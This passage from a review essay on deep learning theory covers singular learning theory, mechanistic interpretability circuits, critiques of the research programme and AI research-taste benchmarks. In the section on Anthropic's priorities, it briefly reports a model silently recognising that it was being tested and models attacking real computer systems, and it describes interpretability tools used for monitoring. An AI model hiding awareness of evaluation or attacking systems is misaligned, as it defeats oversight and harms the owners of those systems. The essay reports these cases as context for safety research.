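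Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to compression. Suppose a sender must transmit a model's weights to a receiver who already has the architecture. With n examples, the weights need only be precise enough to keep the loss within about 1/n of the best. A solution that occupies a large volume needs less precision, and the extra message length is about λ ln n. For a regular model and a million examples, this is about 10 bits per parameter. A singular model needs no bits for directions that the data don't constrain. Their theorem assumes independent examples and a model that can match the true distribution exactly.

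### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can calculate λ directly for a language model, and training rarely reaches a global minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that Lau and colleagues therefore defined a local learning coefficient, which uses only the volume in a neighbourhood of the trained weights. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that the size of this neighbourhood matters. Enlarging it can only lower λ, because the most degenerate point in it dominates the volume.

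To estimate the local coefficient, an experimenter starts from the trained weights and takes many small gradient steps, adding random noise and a pull back towards the starting point to each one. The estimate is τ times the average rise in loss, where a larger τ keeps the weights in regions of lower loss. Along a direction of curvature h, the noise spreads the weight with variance 1/(τh), so the average rise is h/2 · 1/(τh) = 1/(2τ). Multiplying by τ gives 1/2 whatever the curvature, so the method counts the directions that the data constrain, regardless of how steep they are.

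The pull towards the starting weights complicates the count. If it limits displacements to a typical size r, a direction of curvature h contributes

½ · τr²h/(1 + τr²h).

With τr² = 10,000, a curvature of 0.01 contributes almost the full 1/2, a curvature of 0.0001 contributes 1/4, and a curvature of 0.000001 contributes 0.005. The exact value of τr² would be unimportant if there were a clear gap between steep and flat directions.

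Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found no such gap in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The count grew about fifteenfold when they raised τr² from 10,000 to a million. They also found that the usual sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions, so it no longer measures the neighbourhood of the trained network. If the pull is strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflects only the pull. Such samplers also need many passes through the data to settle, according to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes estimating the local volume from a few samples instead.

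The estimates are still informative. Earlier studies of small transformers found that changes in λ mark stages of learning. Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ at checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress. When they compressed the models by rounding the weights to fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This is a useful independent check because nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, but it doesn't show that λ does better than a simpler measure based on curvature.

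### Whether a Bayesian theory applies to gradient descent

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. In the student-teacher experiments described earlier, changing just the size of the initial weights changed which solution training found, which a theory of volumes alone would not predict.

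One reply is that λ can still measure the complexity of the final weights, however training found them. But λ then no longer explains why training reached those weights. Another reply is that Bayesian inference and gradient descent may lead to similar solutions, which would fit Wilson's argument that simple solutions take up the most volume in weight space. Some proponents expect Bayesian odds to determine much of what gradient descent does, but they acknowledge that this remains to be shown.

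Even if the gap were closed, the theory would not fully explain why real networks generalize well. It shows that a very large model need not generalize badly, but it would also have to show that these networks' low-λ solutions suit photographs and text. The formula is also least reliable for language models. For a trillion tokens, ln n is only about 28, so the terms the formula omits may matter as much as λ ln n when two solutions are close.

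Hoogland (2023), in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, called singular learning theory the most likely route to a theory of deep learning, because it relates the structure of individual models to the behaviour of the whole class. A reader replied that a theory should predict non-trivial properties of real networks and that this one did not yet do so. The Pythia results partly answer this objection, but they are measurements of already trained models, and none is a prediction comparable to forecasting a large run's loss from small runs. Simon and colleagues regard singular learning theory as having the same goal as learning mechanics but different tools.

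### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained network performs a task. Its practitioners look for features, which are quantities the network represents internally, and circuits, which are groups of components that compute and use those features.

The circuit that Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B is a good example. The model reads a string of nested brackets and must predict the next closing bracket, which requires keeping track of the most recent bracket still open. A programmer would use a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when it is closed. The researchers removed the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time, then traced the paths between those that mattered. They assigned 26 components to five stages, which encode the bracket, update the stack, read off the type required, turn it into a closing bracket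 and shape the final prediction.

They then checked that the model uses these quantities. When they deleted the directions that carry the stack in the outputs of the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at about 60 per cent. Such interventions are necessary because researchers can easily find information that a network doesn't use. Even before training, a simple linear formula could recover the nesting depth quite accurately from the model's activations.

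The account is partial, because the model kept about 76 per cent of its preference for the right bracket over a wrong one when the researchers restricted 24 of the components to the directions they had identified. The eight attention heads in the first layer also compensate for one another. Removing all eight does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, so removing components one at a time would underestimate their importance.

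Researchers know what algorithm to look for when a model matches brackets, but not for most of what a language model does. Many have therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* used a scaling law to express how much these autoencoders leave out. Replacing the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version usually made the model as poor as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss of a model like Chinchilla by only about 0.08 nats, so a small increase in loss can mean that the autoencoder misses a large part of what the model has learned.

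Researchers now disagree about whether the second network is necessary. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly legible already. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) had one main function, 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent were still unexplained. In 2023 an automated project at OpenAI had rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model interpretable. The new percentages depend on how one distinguishes one function from two. Because they concern neurons, they don't contradict the superposition explanation of scaling laws, which relies on overlaps between the vectors that represent tokens.

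### Testing the geometry against a known circuit

Ji and colleagues compared their estimates of λ with the bracket circuit. If a component contributes more to the task, removing it should have a larger effect, and its weights should have less freedom to move. At the end of training, the rank correlation between estimated λ and the effect of removal was 0.64 across the 144 components. For brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, it was only 0.16.

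They also followed every component through 154 checkpoints. Changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own effect with the typical effect across the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend that all the components share.

The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the circuit's growth (a correlation of 0.09). As a circuit component became more important, its loss mostly grew steeper along directions that the data already constrained, which doesn't change the count. The result also gave little sign that singular learning theory's distinctive mathematics was needed. That mathematics concerns effects beyond ordinary curvature, which typically made up about 0.03 per cent of the estimate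 near the trained weights, so at this scale a researcher could have obtained nearly the same numbers from the Hessian. The evidence comes from one model and one artificial task.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of behaviour to psychology. They also propose a division of labour in which interpretability connects the other two. For bracket matching, a researcher in learning mechanics would ask how accuracy should improve with data, an interpretability researcher would ask which attention heads keep track of the open brackets, and a researcher studying behaviour would ask whether the model writes code that runs.

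The analogy fairly represents what each level leaves out. Learning mechanics works with precise quantities, but none of them shows what a network has learned about brackets, which is one reason some critics find the programme too unambitious. Interpretability studies meaning, but Simon and colleagues consider it still largely qualitative. They hope a theory of training will help interpretability as evolution helped biology, by explaining how the parts came to be there.

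They want theorists to formalize four assumptions on which interpretability researchers rely, and to find out when each one holds:

- Linear representation: a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.
- Locality: a feature or circuit occupies a limited set of components.
- Sparsity: any one feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs.
- Compositionality: complicated computations combine simpler, modular ones.

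The bracket circuit supports the first assumption, since deleting a few directions removed most of the skill. It also shows that locality needs a careful definition, because several heads can share a function. Language models arrange the months of the year in a circle, which requires a plane instead of a single direction. The word "feature" also has no agreed definition. In learning mechanics, feature learning means any substantial change in the representations, whether or not a person could name what changed.

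### Fourier features in modular addition

Theory has already explained one mechanism that interpretability researchers discovered. The task is addition with remainders, like adding hours on a clock. With seven hours, 5 + 4 gives 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on a larger version of this task and found that it had turned addition into rotation. With seven hours, such a network represents a number a by

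cos(2πka/7) and sin(2πka/7),

where the frequency k is a whole number. It combines the two inputs with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7). The score reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.

Simon and colleagues cite several papers that try to explain these waves from first principles. In one, Morwani and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer and squaring as its activation function. Such a network can form the products in the identity from squares, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. They prove that, for weights of a given size, the solutions that separate right answers from wrong ones by the widest margin are built from such waves.

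Using several frequencies widens the margin between the right answer and the wrong ones. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score cos(2π/7) = 0.62, a margin of 0.38. Averaged over k = 1, 2 and 3, the right answer still scores 1 but every wrong answer scores −1/6, so the margin rises to 1.17. Training with cross-entropy tends to widen margins, which links the waves to the training procedure. The theorem matches the transformer only partly, because it covers a simpler network and the transformer used only a few of the available frequencies. Theorists could also exploit an exact symmetry in the task, and most of language has nothing comparable.

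### Anthropic's change of priorities

The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent years on the most ambitious version of this biology, trying to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and more urgent needs had appeared. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output catches less. The team also investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems, and it needs to know what the model was representing when it acted.

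A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025).

The newer tools are meant to give partial explanations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognized that it was being tested but had not said so. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in monitoring, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons detect harmful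 text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

For interpretability, the decision means judging an explanation by whether it helps someone catch or fix a problem, even if it covers only a small part of the network. The decision doesn't show that full explanation is impossible, and Cammarata argues in an essay that the outlook is better than researchers had feared.

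Learning mechanics may lose some of its best material, because the modular-addition theory began with a complete description of a mechanism and fewer teams may now produce such descriptions. The planning horizons also differ, since Simon and colleagues hope to see their main open problems solved within a decade. But one of the team's stated needs is to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, which is a question about training dynamics. Singular learning theorists need complete circuits too, because without them they can't tell whether a change in λ reflects a new mechanism or a trend across the whole model.

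### What each programme can deliver

| | Learning mechanics | Singular learning theory | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | The course of training and averages such as loss and sharpness | The complexity of a solution and when it changes | How a network performs a task |
| For which network | A family, including larger members not yet trained | A trained checkpoint, or an ideal Bayesian learner | One trained network |
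| Precision | Within 0.3 per cent for the final loss of one large model | Rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing components, in one test | 76 per cent of the preference for the right answer kept, in one circuit |
| Cost | A set of small training runs, or a calculation | Long sampling or curvature measurements at every checkpoint | Detailed work on each task, with fresh checks on each network |

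The precision figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the programmes. Researchers can't learn about brackets from a loss forecast accurate to within 0.3 per cent, or about a larger model's loss from the bracket circuit.

The work each approach requires also grows differently. A set of small runs can guide a training run more than a hundred times as large, and the same scaling law applies to every model in the family. To measure curvature across Pythia-1B's training, Ji and colleagues needed about 2.8 million Hessian-vector products, each of which takes roughly as much computation as a few gradients. That process at least runs automatically, whereas identifying the circuit took judgement at every stage. The circuit's 26 components account for part of one skill in a model far smaller than those now in use.

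## Arguments over whether the programme can succeed and is worth pursuing

A set of small runs can guide a much larger one only where the same laws hold for both, and learning mechanics needs many more such laws than researchers have found. Simon and colleagues expect them to turn up. Their argument has four premises:

- Researchers can measure everything that happens in training, and they wrote the rules it follows.
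- Some aggregate quantities, such as the loss and the sharpness, obey simple laws.
- Models simple enough to solve reproduce some of these laws.
- Other sciences, mechanics above all, grew from scattered laws and simple models into general theories.

### Testing the premises

Being able to measure everything doesn't guarantee that there is a pattern to find. A programmer can record every intermediate value as a cryptographic hash function scrambles a password, but the function is designed so that no simple statistic predicts the result. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that the exact list of calculations that produced a network's weights and outputs is already a perfect explanation of that network. This explanation is of little use because none of it carries over to the next network. Full measurement does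 make a wrong theory easy to refute, which is an advantage over most sciences.

Some aggregates do follow laws, but researchers found them by trying many quantities and reporting the ones that showed a regular pattern. If a hundred groups each plotted ten statistics that follow no law, and 1 per cent of the plots happened to look like straight lines over the range measured, the literature would gain ten false laws and no record of the other 990 attempts. Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrate the danger with a parody, using a statistic that has no plausible role in helping networks to generalize. They rounded the parameters of several networks and counted how many were prime numbers. The count tracked test performance in an example of double descent and in one of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later.

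Researchers can reduce this selection bias by testing a proposed law on networks that nobody had examined when it was proposed. The edge of stability passes this test well. But testing can't fix another selection problem, because the quantities that follow laws may not be the ones people need. Physicists also study what is convenient, but some of those quantities matter in practice, as pressure does for engines. Loss matters to developers in the same way. Finding some averages that follow laws is good evidence that others do, but much weaker evidence that any simple law governs, for example, whether a model will deceive its users.

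Solvable models reproduce some of the laws, but reproducing a curve is weak evidence for a model when several others can do the same. Theorists have derived power laws for the loss from the dimension of the data, from the frequency of skills and from overlapping representations. Nguyen (2026), who works at Google DeepMind and is not one of the paper's fourteen authors, complains in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that several plausible explanations often fit the same behaviour and that researchers propose many of them after the fact. The evidence for a model is stronger when it predicts a number, as the parabola does for the sharpness plateau. Nguyen finds that only a few frameworks extrapolate well, and gives infinite-width limits and scaling laws as examples.

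The appeal to history also suffers from selection, because people remember the successes, such as Kepler's laws leading to Newton's and steam engines leading to thermodynamics. The Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, gave nearly the right distances for Uranus and Ceres before either was discovered. But it put Neptune at 38.8 times the Earth's distance, when the true figure is about 30, and no theory of the planets grew out of it.

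### Barak's doubt

In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022) questions whether physics is the right precedent. He observes that physicists can sometimes find one theory that both predicts best and explains best, while in many other fields the two goals conflict. A model that predicts who will get a disease may use any number of genes, which doesn't help a biologist looking for a few to study in the laboratory. The goals also conflicted for a time in astronomy. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, with its many adjustable circles, predicted the planets' positions more accurately than Copernicus's first model, although Copernicus's model was a better starting point for an explanation.

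Barak strongly suspects that no full theory of deep learning exists, and expects that different aspects will need different approaches. Barak finds that large-scale training has more in common with teaching a student than with ordinary curve fitting, although the code looks like curve fitting. Mixing subjects does no harm, new abilities can appear suddenly, and engineers step in when progress stalls. According to Meta's log of one large run, engineers changed the optimizer partway through and considered a different activation function.

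Simon and colleagues also say that their theory should not describe everything, so the disagreement is about the narrower question of whether the separate results will join together. In the interview with Imbue, Simon called the existing results pockets of order, and hoped that researchers would widen them and link them into something like a comprehensive theory within about a decade. The one good example of such a link is Greg Yang's framework for wide networks, which contains both the lazy limit and the mean-field limit as special cases. Elsewhere the results remain separate. The four premises make more pockets likely, but they give much less support to the prospect of a single theory.

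### Decades of failure, and models that are too simple

Researchers have sought a theory of neural networks for decades, so a sceptic may ask why the next decade should be different. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that some of the phenomena worth explaining appeared only with the large models of the last few years, and that the field now attracts many more physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. They add that major sciences usually took several decades to develop.

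This answer is partly fair. Much of the earlier effort went into worst-case guarantees, and their failure is weak evidence against average-case predictions. But physicists were already working out the average behaviour of simple learning machines in the 1980s, so the average-case approach has also had decades to produce results. Its recent results are a better argument for it than its supposed youth. The neural tangent kernel, the edge of stability, μP and the prediction of a data exponent from the statistics of text all date from 2018 or later.

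Some theorists are less optimistic. In *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, a set of slides for fellow theorists, Telgarsky lists as an open problem the conditions under which gradient descent learns features. The only general tool is the neural tangent kernel, which describes networks that learn no features. One proof shows that a two-layer ReLU network benefits from feature learning when the target is the product of two input components, but the proof fails with the usual initial weights or when the target depends on three components. The proof for multi-index models described earlier covers many more tasks, but it still assumes Gaussian inputs. Telgarsky also says that the current theory of depth offers no practical guidance, and reports a colleague's view that theorists who analyse existing algorithms should "accept being left behind".

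Simon and colleagues concede that building the theory up to large language models will be difficult. In the meantime they hope for "local theories", each of which explains one part of training well enough to be useful. Besides scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer, they point to theoretically motivated optimizers and to data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the training examples that shaped it. Some attribution methods use the neural tangent kernel, because the training examples most similar to an input x under that kernel have the most influence on the prediction at x.

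Local theories show that a theory can be useful before it is complete, but not that anyone will complete it. Critics also disagree about how useful local theories are.

### LawrenceC's review

The most detailed criticism came from LawrenceC, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong. In *Quick Paper Review* (April 2026), LawrenceC described the paper by Simon and colleagues as a manifesto for one research agenda rather than a neutral assessment of the evidence. This seemed forgivable to LawrenceC because most people in AI are pessimistic about deep learning theory, including some who used to work on it. LawrenceC thought Simon and colleagues made a stronger case that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful.

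LawrenceC thinks the field has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew, and has mainly led to more research of the same kind. The notable exception is hyperparameter scaling, with μP as the classic example. But LawrenceC argued that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or with a rough calculation on a toy model, and reported hearing from deep learning engineers that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with language models.

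The complaint that the theory explains facts already known is largely right. Experimenters saw the edge of stability and neural collapse before theorists derived them, and scaling laws still have no agreed derivation. Exceptions include the central flow and the exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted from text, though both tests used small networks.

The point about μP is weaker. The arithmetic of random and agreeing terms showed that a rough calculation gives the rule, but a rough calculation is still theory. Finding the rule by experiment alone would have been laborious. Three kinds of layer each need a power of the width for the initial weights and another for the learning rate, which makes six exponents. Trying only five values for each would give 15,625 combinations, each to be tested at several widths. Nobody would search so blindly, but theory is what narrows the search. As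 for usefulness, several published recipes for language models include variants of μP, so the engineers LawrenceC consulted don't represent all developers.

LawrenceC's last objection is that learning mechanics is not ambitious enough. It offers no hope of finding out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be a rigorous tool for auditing that network. Even moderate programmes in mechanistic interpretability have more ambitious goals. LawrenceC concluded that learning mechanics could achieve everything its proponents hope for and still fall short of "a scientific theory of deep learning".

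This reading of the title is correct. Whether the more modest aim is a fault depends on the alternatives, and the more ambitious interpretability programmes have been scaling back their goals. LawrenceC still liked the paper, praised its authors for setting out their beliefs where others could challenge them, and advised anyone serious about interpretability to skim it.

### The partial change of mind

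A few days later LawrenceC published a follow-up, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC's view of the infinite-width work had changed after talking with past collaborators and looking at the literature again.

LawrenceC had associated that work mainly with the neural tangent kernel, which is elegant but describes networks that don't learn features. Greg Yang's μP built on earlier research at Google Brain, but LawrenceC had seen it as one brilliant person's isolated achievement, partly because two different lines of research were both called "mean-field theory". The Google Brain researchers had studied how signals travel forwards and backwards through a deep network before training starts. In a very wide network with random weights, the inputs to each neuron follow a Gaussian distribution, so a theorist can calculate their variances and correlations one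 layer at a time. Yang's theorems include some of these calculations as special cases.

The history matters because a tradition in which people build on each other's results gives more reason to expect further progress than a single stroke of genius does. LawrenceC now credits deep learning theory with at least one such tradition, which has made falsifiable predictions that held up in practice. When mathematically inclined newcomers ask what to study, LawrenceC will now answer "probably the Mean Field Theory and Tensor Programs work" instead of shrugging or suggesting singular learning theory.

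LawrenceC still thinks the field is far from establishing a theory that explains why overparameterized networks generalize, why particular architectures work and which features a network learns. The follow-up also omits a qualification to the confirmed predictions, which is that μP works at least partly for reasons other than the ones its derivation gives.

### Whether low-level theory can reach behaviour

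Most people who worry about AI care about what a model does, and a theory of gradients and averages may be too far removed from that behaviour to help. Simon and colleagues respond by pointing to their three levels of study, in which learning mechanics corresponds to physics. In the Imbue interview, Simon granted that it would be very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but said that without atomic physics nobody could explain why neurons fire.

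Nguyen questions the comparison because deep learning researchers often can't tell whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the optimizer, the training data or some mixture of these. In a mature science, researchers can usually assign a question to a level, such as the atom or the cell, and answer it there. If questions about deep learning can't be divided this way, each group of specialists may leave the hardest ones to the others.

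So far no one has derived an important behaviour of a large language model from the laws of its training. The explanation of why models represent the months in a circle comes closest, but it covers only how a model represents a few words. The objection is therefore correct about the present theory, but it is not a reason to avoid studying the subjects the theory does cover.

### Whether the answer lies in the data

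A reader of LawrenceC's review saw the theory's poor record as a reason to study data instead. Deep learning theory had become quite sophisticated, the reader wrote, but still had great trouble connecting with the most advanced models, so the missing complexity was probably in the data. By analogy, knowing how a neuron works doesn't explain a brain, but it helps show how much of the explanation must lie in how neurons are organized. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but theorists have no principled way to derive this from the loss functions for the three tasks.

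LawrenceC answered that the theory of 2016 was also sophisticated and unhelpful, so knowing that a theory is both is little help in deciding where to look next. Generalization depends on both the learner and the data, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset. LawrenceC also asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists.

Simon and colleagues say that both theories are necessary and count a theory of data as part of their programme. The two lead authors told Imbue that they lean towards the data. Simon is attracted to the idea that the real complexity is in the data, and would like to remove every hyperparameter from a network to study how the simplest possible learner responds to arbitrary data. Kunin admitted that theorists sometimes leave the data until last because they are drawn to problems that suit their favourite mathematical tools, even though the data is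 probably the most important piece.

The experiments support the view that both the data and the learner matter. An image network did far better after ordinary training than after lazy training on the same images. Networks with the same architecture and settings generalized from true labels but not from random ones. Predicting scaling exponents from text required two statistics of the language and an assumption about how quickly a network learns to use nearby words.

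That last result is the best reason to work on data now, but it also shows why the work is hard. A collection of text has endless statistics, and researchers find out which ones matter by looking at what networks learn. Cagnetta and colleagues needed a trained network to measure one of their two statistics. A theory of data may therefore be hard to develop separately from a theory of learning.

### Studying what seldom happens in practice

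Jeffares and van der Schaar criticize the choice of what to explain, rather than theory itself. They examine three popular puzzles: double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis. The last is the idea that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could do equally well if trained alone. By June 2025 the papers that introduced the three ideas had 7,272 citations in total, and 149 papers at the 2024 NeurIPS conference mentioned at least one of the ideas.

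Double descent, grokking and lottery tickets did not have much direct importance for people who train large models. Double descent usually disappears with ordinary regularization and generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models. Experimenters had seen grokking mainly on small artificial tasks such as arithmetic, or after greatly enlarging the initial weights. Lottery tickets exist, but the original method for finding one requires training the large network first, so it doesn't save the computation that training a smaller network was meant to save. Jonathan Frankle, who co-proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, has said that people should no longer treat it as a research area.

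Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying such odd cases, but to use them to test general theories and stop inventing a separate explanation for each. Double descent, for example, tested the belief that a model with too many parameters must overfit. One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that a noisy guess is still better than a random one.

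Later work has softened the claim about grokking, which may look irrelevant only because it takes a milder form in practice. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) confirms that language models do not first memorize most of their data and then suddenly generalize. But it finds smaller delays, in which performance on particular benchmark tasks jumps after the training loss has levelled off. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for similar delays in learning grammar from ordinary text. It also notes that a study of large mixture-of-experts models tested them only after some fine-tuning, so the delays in that study may not come from pretraining alone.

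Some parts of learning mechanics meet this standard better than others. Scaling laws and learning-rate transfer matter in every large training run. Full-batch gradient descent and modular addition rarely occur outside research, so work on them is worthwhile only if it leads to something more general. The study of full-batch training led to a related limit for small batches and to flows that describe Adam. The theory of modular addition has not yet led to anything comparable for language.

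### Whether AI will do the work first

One objection is that if AI systems will soon do research better than people, there may be little point in training human theorists now. Simon and colleagues replied in April that theory is already useful, and that major progress is more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone. They added that human oversight of AI will require a theory people can understand. LawrenceC considered this their weakest reply, mainly because of doubts about how useful current theory is.

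The objection has become stronger since then. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. They recruited 24 human experts and set eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. On each problem, they compared the models with the best attempt by any expert who tried it, measuring how much computation each spent on successive experiments to reach a given score. A model that matches the expert's score with half the computation counts as having twice the expert's taste.

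The models' efficiency had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Another year at the faster rate would multiply it by 16, with a range of 5 to 130 because the rate is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn consider this efficiency a key input to forecasts of AI progress because it multiplies the computing power a laboratory has for experiments. They have not released the tasks, which keeps the tasks out of training data but makes the result harder for others to check.

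Learning mechanics is particularly exposed to automation. Simon and colleagues present complete measurement and experiments that take few resources as advantages of the field, and an automated researcher needs both. AI systems can also now prove difficult new theorems.

But *TasteVal* gives the model a fixed problem, so it does not test the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as a separate part of research taste. Two other studies suggest that models are weaker at choosing problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared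 their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Both studies score a model by how well it agrees with people, so a model with better ideas than the researchers would also score badly. This makes the studies poor evidence that human judgement will remain necessary for long. AI will probably do a large share of this research, and may be doing most of it well before the end of the ten years that Simon and colleagues allow for their open problems. A student who enters the field only to be the first to derive a scaling exponent takes a considerable risk.

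Whether people would still need a theory they can understand depends on what the theory is used for. An engineer can test a formula for the learning rate on a few small runs without knowing where it came from. Such testing is enough when a mistake shows up quickly and does little harm, but not when nobody can safely run the test, or when the system that supplies the theory is also the one under examination. A supervisor then has to judge whether the theory's assumptions hold, which requires understanding them. In a mild example, the μP rule passed its tests for years before researchers who knew its derivation measured the alignment it assumed and found that this alignment did not last.

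Nguyen raises the possibility that no description of what large networks compute is short and simple enough for people to grasp. If so, AI could produce accurate theories that people could test but not understand, and humans would have to oversee AI without the understanding that Simon and colleagues want them to have.

### Safety and regulation

Simon and colleagues give safety as one of three reasons for their project, along with scientific curiosity and better engineering. They argue that AI will probably need some regulation, and that a technology nobody can clearly describe is difficult to regulate. Simon was more hesitant in the Imbue interview, where he said he was "never quite sure" how central to make safety. He hoped for a way to describe models that goes beyond raw figures such as the number of training tokens or arithmetic operations. Kunin hoped that data attribution would help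 with copyright disputes and regulation.

| Hoped-for benefit | What researchers have so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what a training run will produce | Forecasts of its loss | Forecasts of dangerous abilities or of goals |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | Attribution methods that use the neural tangent kernel | Attribution reliable enough for a court or regulator |
| Foundations for interpretability | Derivations of a few mechanisms, such as the waves in modular addition | Definitions of features and circuits that hold in large models |
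| Better terms for regulation | Laws relating loss to parameters, data and compute | Quantities that track risk |

The existing empirical laws can already reveal a weakness in rules based on training computation. Suppose a regulator imposes duties on any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Bergsma and colleagues estimated that a developer can reach the same loss with a much smaller model by using more computation to train it. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, with the smaller one above it, even though that model takes less computation to run and so is easier to use widely. A rule based on loss would not measure danger either, since models with the same loss can behave differently.

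Nguyen gives a better argument that theory matters for safety. Developers can make systems more capable by trying things and keeping whatever raises a benchmark score. Safety also depends on what a system must never do, even in situations its developers haven't tested. They therefore need to know whether it will keep to the intended goals outside the conditions it was trained in, and they can't learn this from benchmarks alone.

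Learning mechanics has little to offer yet on how goals carry over to new situations. Its predictions of test error assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, and its scaling laws describe average loss on similar text. Nguyen notes that researchers lack a generally reliable way to tell when an input counts as different from the training data. A theory of how goals carry over would be a major extension of the programme, and Simon and colleagues do not list it among their ten open directions.

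Developers have so far used the programme's results mostly for purposes other than safety. μP and scaling laws help companies train larger models with less trial and error. In the comments on the follow-up, LawrenceC agreed with a reader that μP by itself has almost no relevance to safety. The programme has probably done more to speed up AI development than to make it safer.
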